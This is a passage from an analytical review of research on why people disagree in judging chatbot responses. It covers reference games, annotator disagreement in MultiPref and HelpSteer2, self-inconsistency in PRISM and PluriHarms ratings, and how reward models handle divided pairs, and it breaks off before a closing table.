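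Participants repeated their own choice 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report an average reliability between people of 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be literally true of questions with two options, because two people will match about half the time even if opinion is evenly split, and more often if it isn't. The 33% must therefore be some other statistic. If it is a correlation, an average of 0.5 would correspond to about 67% matching choices under the assumptions of the previous section. People still agree with themselves more than with each other, but the gap is smaller than the one between 88% and 50%.

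To count the versions of each concept, the researchers sorted participants into clusters with similar patterns of answers. Their statistical model favours fewer clusters unless the data justify more. They set its noise level to match the 88%, so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't count as a new concept. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

They then estimated how many versions the sample had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count species. The basic formula is:

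estimated total = observed + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of versions held by only one person, and f₂ is the number held by exactly two. If 100 people hold ten versions between them, with four held by one person each and two held by two people each, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Many versions with a single holder suggest that more remain unseen. Using a refined form of this formula, the researchers conclude that at least ten to thirty versions exist even for common nouns.

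The chance that two random people share a version is a better measure of disagreement than the number of versions, because nearly everyone might hold the same version even if there are several. That chance was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

Participants were largely unaware of these differences. On most questions, they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, whatever the true share was. Even those who gave very rare answers typically thought they were in the majority. A user who expects others to understand a word as she does has little reason to explain it in a request.

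But the similarity questions are ambiguous. A penguin is like a whale in where it lives and like a chicken in its biology. A participant who settled on one basis at the start would answer consistently throughout the session, and might choose the other a week later. Both sets of answers came from the same session, so the 88% isn't evidence that the differences last. A second experiment partly addresses this ambiguity by asking 1,000 people yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model's estimates of the number of versions were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. That disagreement could be about seals or about what counts as graceful.

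### Choosing what an ambiguous message refers to

Reference games test interpretation more directly, because a listener has to work out which object a speaker means. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, showed 60 online participants three objects and a message that supposedly came from another player. Speakers could mention only a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat. The researchers dropped the participants who made the most errors, leaving 51. Each played 66 rounds, including 12 with a simple inference and 12 with a complex one.

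In a simple round, the message might be "red hat" when both a robot and a green monster are wearing one. A speaker who meant the monster could have said "green monster", but there is no message for "robot", so the robot is the better guess. In a complex round, the message might be "green monster" when one green monster has a red hat, another has a blue hat, and a robot also has a red hat. A speaker who meant the monster with the blue hat could have said "blue hat", which fits nothing else. The monster with the red hat is the better guess because "red hat" would also have fit the robot.

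Participants chose the better guess in 77% of simple rounds and 57% of complex ones. Franke and Degen compared two explanations. In the population-level model, all listeners are Gricean (after the philosopher Paul Grice), which means that they expect speakers to choose the most informative message and allow for that, with some random error. In the individual-level model, there are three kinds of listener:

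| Kind of listener | Expectation about the speaker | Simple rounds | Complex rounds | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | None beyond a true message | Guesses | Guesses | 30% |
| Exhaustive | Picks any true message | Solves | Guesses | 56% |
| Gricean | Picks the most informative true message | Solves | Solves | 14% |

The population-level model's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the average choices of listeners and speakers, but the model described few individual listeners well. The listeners' choices were about 36 billion times more probable under the mixed model than under one in which 95% of listeners were Gricean. The average of 57% in complex rounds came mostly from many people who guessed and a few who were usually right.

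Speakers were more alike. In a separate experiment with 50 people choosing the messages, an estimated 84% were Gricean. The data slightly favoured a model with 95% Gricean speakers over the unrestricted mixture, but were strong evidence against a model with 99%.

To fit the individual-level model, Franke and Degen had to assume that each person reasons the same way throughout. They call this assumption "generally dubious" but defend it here because listeners' choices didn't change noticeably over the rounds. They leave open whether someone who is Gricean in this game would also be Gricean in another task. Other research suggests that some people have no fixed approach. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites work by Heyman and Schaeken on inferences like the one from "some" to "not all". In that work, one group of people consistently drew the inference, another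 consistently read the words literally, and a third was inconsistent.

Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026) explain the three kinds of listener differently in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*. They argue that people start with a simple strategy and try more demanding ones only when experience gives them a reason to. Computer simulations of such players reproduced the known differences between listeners. In a follow-up experiment, people who were generally more persistent in looking for strategies also drew more of the inferences, although some results didn't match the simulations' numerical predictions. Mayn and Demberg had earlier linked success in the game to scores on Raven's Matrices, a puzzle test that involves no communication.

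If they are right, the differences may still be lasting, since persistence can be a stable trait. But that trait would concern how people approach puzzles, and knowing it would do little to help an assistant work out what a user means by a request. Duff and colleagues also point to experiments by Sikos and others in which people played a single round that required the complex inference, and hardly anyone seemed to draw it. People who read an unfamiliar message once may therefore be more alike than people who have had 66 rounds to develop a strategy.

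## Why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Most requests to a chatbot call for a written answer, which search queries and reference games don't involve. Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement about such answers in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2, with its high-disagreement samples restored, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators.

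The two datasets also used different kinds of annotators. MultiPref's team recruited 189 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each judged about 225 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with the same data, reports 227 annotators and says that two of the four for each pair had a graduate degree in a relevant field, while the other two were ordinary crowd workers. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators were all based in the United States, worked through the data-labelling company Scale AI and judged about 75 examples each.

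### How often annotators split

Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores counts as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. If one annotator scores two responses 4 and 2 while another scores them 3 and 4, the pair is diverging. If the first annotator had scored them 4 and 3, the pair wouldn't be diverging, because both preferences would be slight.

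By this definition, 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's are diverging. Under a stricter definition, which requires a significant preference on each side, HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref. The rates also depend on how many people judge each pair. If 80% of people would choose the same response, three annotators will split 48% of the time, four 59% and five 67%. So neither dataset's rate is a general measure of how often people disagree about chatbot answers.

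Kappa depends less on the number of annotators because it compares them two at a time. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers weighted each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, which makes this kappa almost the same as the correlation between two annotators if their averages and spreads are similar. So roughly 27% of the variation in MultiPref's preferences is shared, and 39% of the variation in HelpSteer2's. The rest is a mix of individual taste and inconsistency, and separating them would require the same annotators to judge the same items more than once.

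Older papers on training chatbots usually gave a single agreement rate as a check on data quality, such as the 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because they come from other prompts and instructions and don't explain why people disagreed. *HelpSteer2* notes that its annotators rarely judged the same sets of samples, which makes it hard to track how two particular people disagree across many prompts.

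### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why annotators split, Zhang and colleagues read diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Pretending to be a PostgreSQL server: a description or a terminal | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Comparing two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
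| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Disciplining a pet: rejecting physical methods or listing some | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum: declaring it impossible or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
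| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | The Sieve of Eratosthenes as a way to find a generator | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are shares of the diverging pairs and add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2, so the average pair had about 1.6 causes. The researchers developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled another 50 from each to test their agreement, and they often differed about why a pair had divided people. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. On a measure that gives credit for partly overlapping sets, they scored 0.68 and 0.62.

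Safety and competing refusals appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset for testing whether chatbots avoid harm. Together they affect 20% to 36% of its diverging pairs, depending on how much the two categories overlap, or 8% to 14% of all its pairs. In MultiPref 39% of pairs diverge, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, so the choice of prompts could explain much of the 15-point gap.

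### How many disputes are about what the user wanted

Underspecified tasks are the clearest cases of annotators disagreeing about what a request calls for. Annotators disagree on 39% of MultiPref pairs, and 20% of those pairs involve underspecified tasks, or about 8% of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, they disagree on 24% of pairs, and 22% of those involve underspecified tasks, or about 5% of all pairs. If the 20% and 22% figures come from the 100-pair samples, sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 11% of all pairs for MultiPref and 4% to 7% for HelpSteer2.

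These numbers may also be too low because a pair belongs in the category only if its two responses act on different valid readings of the prompt. If both responses had described a PostgreSQL server, no annotator could have chosen the terminal reading, and the ambiguity would have gone unnoticed.

Some disagreements in other categories may also be about what the user wanted. The user who asked about Schrödinger's cat had overheard the term and wasn't sure what it meant. An annotator who prefers the simpler explanation may be guessing that the user knows no physics, and Zhang and colleagues describe complexity as a matter of users' different backgrounds and goals. The garbled sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", falls under capabilities, but annotators could be disagreeing about whether the user meant 27 − 7. Annotators may also have to guess what length the user wants, since someone choosing a necklace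 might want a quick tip or a thorough guide.

Interpretation accounts for at most 68% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2's, or about 27% and 18% of all pairs. These maximums assume that every dispute over length or complexity is about what the user wanted, and that none of these disputes overlap with one another or with underspecified tasks. The true shares are probably well below them, since some people just like short answers. But the categories don't distinguish a taste for brevity from a belief that the user wanted brevity. A model personalized to an annotator could use that taste when the annotator is the user, while the belief is a guess about somebody else.

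### Does a reason for disagreeing show a lasting preference?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), who argue in *Position* for preserving disagreement in datasets, go further, citing Zhang and colleagues' study as showing that divergence is systematic rather than random and that pure annotation error explains less than 25% of it.

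The categories don't establish this. The last one covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or forgive, so it doesn't count the annotators' own mistakes, which are hard to see in the text. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short response, the result looks like a dispute about verbosity. Nearly any two responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one. Finding one makes carelessness less likely but doesn't rule it out. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues accept that it remains difficult to reliably separate real differences from sloppiness, and they cite work in which annotators' explanations helped but didn't settle the matter.

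Careful annotators can also waver when they have no settled view. This may be common, because *ResponseRank* reports that about 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties. If annotators often have no preference between two responses, they presumably also often have only a slight one, and small things could then decide their choice. Some disagreements may also be between the experts and the crowd workers, which would make them differences between groups.

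MultiPref could provide a partial test even without repeated pairs, because each annotator judged so many. A researcher could split each annotator's pairs in half, find the people who favoured shorter responses in one half, and check whether they also did so in the other, compared with others who judged the same pairs. If they did, a preference for brevity persists across prompts. Zhang and colleagues studied the spread of opinions on each pair, not whether the same people consistently took the same side.

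Forced choices can also make people look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept any number of three responses to a prompt. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people. Chua and colleagues interpret this as consensus that picking a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result is better evidence that participants find many responses acceptable than that they agree on particular ones. Two annotators who choose different responses might have been content with either, although MultiPref's ties and slight preferences record some of these cases.

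### What reward models learn from divided pairs

Whatever the cause of a split, a reward model should ideally favour neither response strongly when annotators are divided. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained, based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, generally favoured one response as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones, and so did two larger public reward models. The pattern was weaker in one model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, which scored one response above the other by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

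A second test supports the general finding. The researchers checked whether a small lead in score could identify divisive pairs, those on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller lead than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing would give 0.5. Every model that gives each response a single score, including those trained on all the individual judgements, had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, so if anything their leads were slightly larger on divisive pairs.

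Training on every judgement isn't enough, because the model has to predict from the text how annotators will split on a new pair. If it gives each response only one score, it also can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one that divides people into two camps, because both can produce a small difference in scores.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between the two rewards follows a normal distribution:

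r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is A's average lead and the second is the variance of that lead. The correlation ρ allows for annotators who judge similar responses alike, and during training the researchers based it on the share of annotators who called a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. If A leads by 0.5 points on average, the predictions depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

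| Predicted judgement | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 34% | 19% |
| Tie | 34% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 14% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 2% | 16% |

The lead is the same in both columns, but many more people in the right-hand one feel strongly that B is better. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until these percentages match the annotators' actual judgements as closely as possible.

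The new model predicted annotators' choices as well as an ordinary one did (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), and it was better at recognising divisive pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give each of the five scores, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The text of a pair can therefore be used to partly predict whether it will divide people, though not very accurately. It can't be determined from these predictions which side each person will take, or whether they would take it again.

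Language models used as judges have a similar problem. In the same study, one judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones, although on HelpSteer2 it picked a winner less often in diverging pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%). On a separate set of underspecified prompts, responses that covered several readings scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who relied on these scores would discourage chatbots from asking what an ambiguous request means, even when asking is the only way to find out.

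### Asking the same people in a different format

Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 differ in all three, so comparing them can't show which matters most. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept the items and the people the same and changed the task. They took 720 conversations from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm, each with two candidate responses. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students, with two judging each conversation.

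The students judged everything in two formats at different times, with the items in a new order. In one format they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses and chose the better one, or neither, and stated how large the difference was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev treated the higher-rated response as the student's choice:

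| Comparison | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating separately | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, rating and then choosing or the reverse | 60% | 0.50 |

Direct choices and ratings produced similar agreement here, although developers often prefer direct choices because they expect them to be more reliable. More surprisingly, the students agreed little with themselves across the two formats. On the full data, they agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe agreement across formats as weaker than agreement between students, but that is true only after they remove the items on which the students differed most, which is bound to raise agreement between students.

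If we treat kappa as a correlation, the gap of about 0.1 roughly estimates the individual component, and the shared component is about 0.4. The estimate for the individual component is probably too low, because the change of format gave students an extra reason to disagree with themselves but not with each other. The remaining half of the variation combines inconsistency with the effects of the format change.

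The two formats also produced disagreement about different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of the separate ratings and 13% of the direct comparisons. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only 25%, compared with the little over 10% expected by chance. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone under all conditions. They also had language models of up to 8 billion parameters label the data. The items those models disagreed on overlapped with the students' ambiguous items by less than 7%, so disagreement between small models is a poor guide to which requests divide people.

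The 25% is evidence against attributing most disagreement to lasting taste, because the same two students judged each item both times. If they had disagreed because one always wants caution and the other a direct answer, they should usually have disagreed on the same items again. But the comparison exaggerates how much changed. A harsh student and a lenient one can rate a single response three points apart and still agree about which response is better, so some items would count as ambiguous in only one format. Students may also have judged a response differently when they could see the other one. Separating these effects from plain inconsistency would have required the students to repeat one of the formats unchanged.

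## The same person rating the same answer twice

Few preference datasets ask annotators to judge the same thing twice, but some contain accidental repeats. Someone trying several chatbots may type "Hello" to each and get the same reply more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for such repeats. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots with a reward model.) They found a person who had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. If annotators often do this, much of what looks like personal taste is people being inconsistent in their own ratings.

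One of the datasets comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people rated chatbots' responses in their own conversations. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm).

To find near-duplicate prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity between embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM. In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they accepted 0.7. Two ratings by the same person counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

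| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| At least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that contradictions are routine for the typical annotator, and don't come from a few unreliable people.

### Four kinds of rating

They sort ratings into four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. A constructed preference is a judgement someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may change if different ones do. A measurement artifact comes from the rating process, for example when an annotator doesn't read a response or misunderstands the scale.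 A genuine preference is a real attitude, although it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these categories to 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave clearly different ratings to the same model's identical response to the same prompt:

| Category | Example of a response | Its ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 (57%) |
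| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The user's own message, repeated word for word | 47, 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that no good person leads an insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 (2%) |

A developer should treat each category differently, dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and fixing the rating task if it produces artifacts. Constructed preferences are harder to handle because they carry some information. Someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. Only genuine preferences clearly justify methods that treat people differently.

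To classify a case, the researchers had to judge its content, because the ratings alone can't show why someone changed her mind. They asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the exchange. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They take this pattern as support for the categories, but it largely results from their using the type of content as one of their criteria.

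### A private meaning of "helpful"

Annotators can each pass every consistency test and still disagree with one another. Suppose one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A user writes that she has failed an exam. One response explains the rules for retaking it, another consoles her, and the last sets out a revision plan. Each annotator picks a different response. They would make the same choices next month, or if the request were reworded or the responses reordered, because each applies the same meaning every time.

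Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning one question measures different things in different people. To detect it, researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the question or look for items that divide groups of annotators who otherwise give similar answers.

These private meanings are part of the individual component, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue for improving the question rather than personalising the model. That makes sense when annotators judge on behalf of strangers, since clearer instructions could remove the disagreement. It is less convincing when people judge answers to their own requests, because a user who finds emotional support helpful presumably wants it from her assistant, even if the survey's designers meant something else by "helpful".

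### Checking the PRISM contradictions

The 44 cases are in the sample because their ratings differed by at least 15 points. The 57% therefore applies only to contradictory ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use it to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

Many of the 136 pairs in the broader figure aren't exact repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65, and 44 of those came from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different responses, any difference in the person's ratings may be due to the responses themselves.

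A robustness check in the paper's appendix includes far more pairs at the same similarity threshold (43,933), and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. That is about 30 pairs per participant, far more than people are likely to have produced by repeating themselves. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to each opening prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt, which people can reasonably rate differently. The median annotator's rate of 56.4% is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%, and may also come from this larger pool.

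The ratings also depended on which other replies were on the screen. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the original study used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden, and continued with the model they had rated highest. A person whose taste hadn't changed might therefore rate a plain greeting high next to three confused replies and low next to three warmer ones.

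Some of the exact repeats may have been rated on the same occasion. After the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model at each step, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, a participant talking about slavery asked "Do you want to change the topic?" and rated the same answer 90 and 59. The same conversation is unlikely to have happened twice, so these were probably two copies shown together. The different ratings would still be odd, but they wouldn't show that the participant's taste had changed over time. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a rating of exactly 50, which might mean that the participant didn't move the slider, if it started in the middle.

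### Checking the PluriHarms contradictions

All 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, at increasing levels of harm, and kept at most two of them. Similar prompts in the dataset may therefore differ in harm by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat only three of the seven pairs of prompts as equivalent. In the other four, they expect one prompt to be rated more harmful. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils should seem more harmful than asking how it records grades. In about 106 of the 392 pairs of ratings for these four, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. The total of 240 inconsistent pairs appears to include these 106, so over 40% of the apparent contradictions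 are probably correct ratings.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12%, and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor. One annotator rated the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But annotators on average rated the first wording 15 points higher, perhaps because it mentions ignoring alarms. A reaction that most people share belongs to the shared component, even if the researchers consider the two wordings equivalent.

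Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's two ratings. If those differences follow a normal distribution around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however large or small the standard deviation is. A rate near one-third is therefore not surprising.

The rate also can't give the missing term in a variance calculation. If differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points and came entirely from error, each rating would have an error variance of 15²/2, or about 112. That is an eighth of the total variance for someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 (a variance of 900), but half for someone whose ratings have a standard deviation of 15 (a variance of 225).

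### Whether removing inconsistent annotators changes the verdict

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this claim, the researchers measured inconsistency differently, without repeating or rewording prompts. They grouped prompts into themes such as privacy, and compared the variance of a person's ratings within a theme with the variance of her ratings in random sets of prompts. They interpret a ratio of these variances near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

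But a careful annotator can also have a ratio of 1. Suppose she rates five increasingly invasive privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance is 800. If random sets of five prompts also give her a variance of 800, she counts as no more consistent than chance, even though she has put the privacy prompts in the right order. People can therefore look inconsistent on this measure because they distinguish between mild and serious requests on the same theme.

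To test the consequences, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. When they excluded the supposedly inconsistent half of annotators, those with higher ratios, the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) differed from the verdict based on everyone. When they drew only from the half with higher ratios, 11 verdicts differed. The published 18.6% is close to the sum of the two counts (28 of 150, or 18.7%), though the paper doesn't explain it that way. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, so the 11% needs to be compared with that baseline.

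### The authors' replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many annotators does not remove all the inconsistency, because it removes only random errors, and the annotators with higher ratios gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. This gap is real, but it depends on the same doubtful measure. People who distinguish more between mild and serious prompts may give more low ratings.

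They also consider whether better statistical models could absorb the noise, for instance by estimating how noisy each annotator is. They answer that a single noise term can't distinguish someone with no preference from someone whose preference depends on the wording. This is a good reason to collect repeats and rewordings separately, however common either problem is.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the contradictions come from carelessness, noting that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. Ratings of greetings are weak evidence on this point, because someone who moves the slider without thinking and someone who has no opinion would give the same ratings.

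They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-annotation project would take 500 extra annotations and add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that it is still unknown how common these problems are and how they affect finished models. The conceptual argument for measuring inconsistency is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects a fifth or a third of existing judgements.

### People asked again on purpose

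A planned retest avoids most of these problems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and chose again between the same pairs of responses to their own queries, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. The overall rate of 68% understates their consistency a little, since a repeat of "about the same" would count as a mismatch. The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though they probably are.

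Self-agreement matters for judging how well a reward model performs. The paper's model, which had access to a user's stored memories but had learned only from other people's choices, predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time. That is close to the 74% of strong preferences that people repeated themselves. An ideal model could do somewhat better than 74%, but it couldn't get close to 100%.

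People were more consistent in a task that didn't involve preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, while two random ratings would be that close about half the time. Different annotators agreed less well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity in meaning and 0.61 for similarity in form. This suggests that people have their own lasting standards for when two responses mean the same thing, although one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

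### Preferences two years later

Over much longer periods, people say that their general preferences stay the same. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back about two years after the original study and showed them the statements they had written about how AI should behave. Of these, 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. When given the chance, 46.8% edited it, but the edits were mostly small, averaging 121 single-character changes.

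This is an easier test than repeating a choice. People may approve of their own words to be polite or to seem consistent, and most would also approve of a stranger's statement that AI should be accurate and polite. The study didn't ask them to judge anyone else's statement, so the 92.0% combines shared and individual preferences. Someone can also hold a stable general view and still waver between two particular responses.

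The same participants also rated and ranked four chatbots after talking to all of them. The two methods put the same chatbot on top in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. Across all the rankings, the average Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.57. If we ignore ties, roughly 79% of pairs were in the same order. Participants made both judgements in the same sitting, so the disagreement reflects slips and the change of format rather than changing tastes.

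Kirk and colleagues also asked how much participants would pay for each chatbot. Participants gave their highest bid and highest rating to the same chatbot 72.3% of the time. Behavioural measures, such as which chatbot they spoke to first, agreed with their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time. But people might talk first to a chatbot that has given a strange answer, so this isn't strong evidence against their stated preferences.

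### Habits that show up over many judgements

In the Netflix contest, predicting people's new ratings from their old ones revealed lasting taste without repeat ratings. The same method works for ratings of harm. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 one annotator's ratings of 100 PluriHarms prompts and had it predict her ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.5 points, compared with 25.6 when it was given the average ratings of all annotators instead.

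Some of this improvement must come from learning how harshly each person rates in general, which wouldn't help predict a choice between two responses. Li and colleagues' demographic and psychological data explain little even of this general harshness. The traits alone accounted for 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9%. These models included no interactions between traits and prompts, so they could only predict that some kinds of people give higher ratings whatever the prompt.

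Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for individual habits in annotators' explanations. In one of their datasets, four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each decision. The annotators agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41. The researchers trained classifiers to work out which of the four had written an explanation, and tested them on sentence pairs they hadn't seen:

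| What the classifier used | Correct annotator |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Embedding of one annotation, including the sentences | 41.9% |
| Features of writing style, such as length | 50.2% |
| Embedding of one annotation with content reduced | 56.5% |
| Average of 50 embeddings with content reduced | 96.4% |

To reduce the influence of the sentences' content, Chen and colleagues removed the part of each annotation's embedding that pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the two sentences. Without this step, explanations of the same sentences looked alike regardless of who wrote them. The researchers also shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times. Annotators differed from one another much more under the real names than under the shuffled ones, so the patterns didn't come from which sentences they had discussed.

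The 96.4% shows that the habits are reliable, but not that they are large, because averaging 50 annotations makes even a slight habit easy to detect. Some of the habits are only about writing style. For example, one annotator wrote the longest explanations and another used the most words like "might". An assistant with 50 explanations from a user could probably recognise her by such habits but still be unable to predict which of two responses she would choose.

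## Community Alignment: how the answers on offer limit the disagreement seen

An annotator's tastes can affect her choice only if the responses she is offered differ in ways she cares about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that the responses in most preference datasets are too alike to reveal those tastes. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, religious and secular annotators may well make the same choices, which would hide their disagreement.

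A small extension of the earlier statistical model shows how much the responses matter. Suppose that an annotator's preference for one response over another is:

lead = quality gap + leaning × value gap + error

The quality gap is the same for everyone. Her leaning is how far she departs from the average person, for example in wanting religious language, and the value gap is how far the two responses differ in that respect. The variance of the individual component is the variance of people's leanings times the square of the value gap, so doubling the gap quadruples it. If the variances of quality, leaning and error are 40, 10 and 30, the results are:

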